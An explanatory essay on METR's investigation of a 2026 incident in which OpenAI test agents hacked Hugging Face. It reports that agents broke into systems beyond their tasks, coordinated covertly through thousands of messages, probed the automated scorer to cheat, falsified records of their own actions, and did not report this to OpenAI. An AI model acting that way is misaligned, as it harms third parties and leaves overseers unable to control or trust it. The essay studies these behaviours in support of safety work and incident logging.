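Until recently, researchers studying whether AI systems might deceive or escape their developers had to rely mostly on theory and staged experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for six days to study what the agents had done.

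Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR evaluated.

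The agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised coordination, and none that did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

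This lets researchers check some claims that used to be speculative. A safety team that says its monitoring would catch agents working together to break the rules can run that monitoring on the July records and count what it misses. Such work now produces feedback within months, so there is less reason to discount it as guesswork about the future.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is. The 700 agents read the same messages and copied one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. At most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched took part in the message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. We also can't infer the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity from a break-in by agents trying to pass a test, and Narayanan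 and Kapoor's objection still applies to that inference.

The investigation also had limits. METR concentrated on one week and did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Because there was so much material, the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its judgment calls in drafting the report.

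The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, to find out how training produced the behaviour. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Logging incidents also meets Narayanan and Kapoor's test for a good policy, because it would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero. Hugging Face had a break-in, and the same records would help prevent another.

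How much outsiders can learn from such an incident also depends on what the company shows them. The researchers had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI. The company then invited them back twice, first to settle questions about how it had put the data together and later to give them more complete records. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report's scientific value and hopes other companies will give outside investigators similar access to their own incidents.
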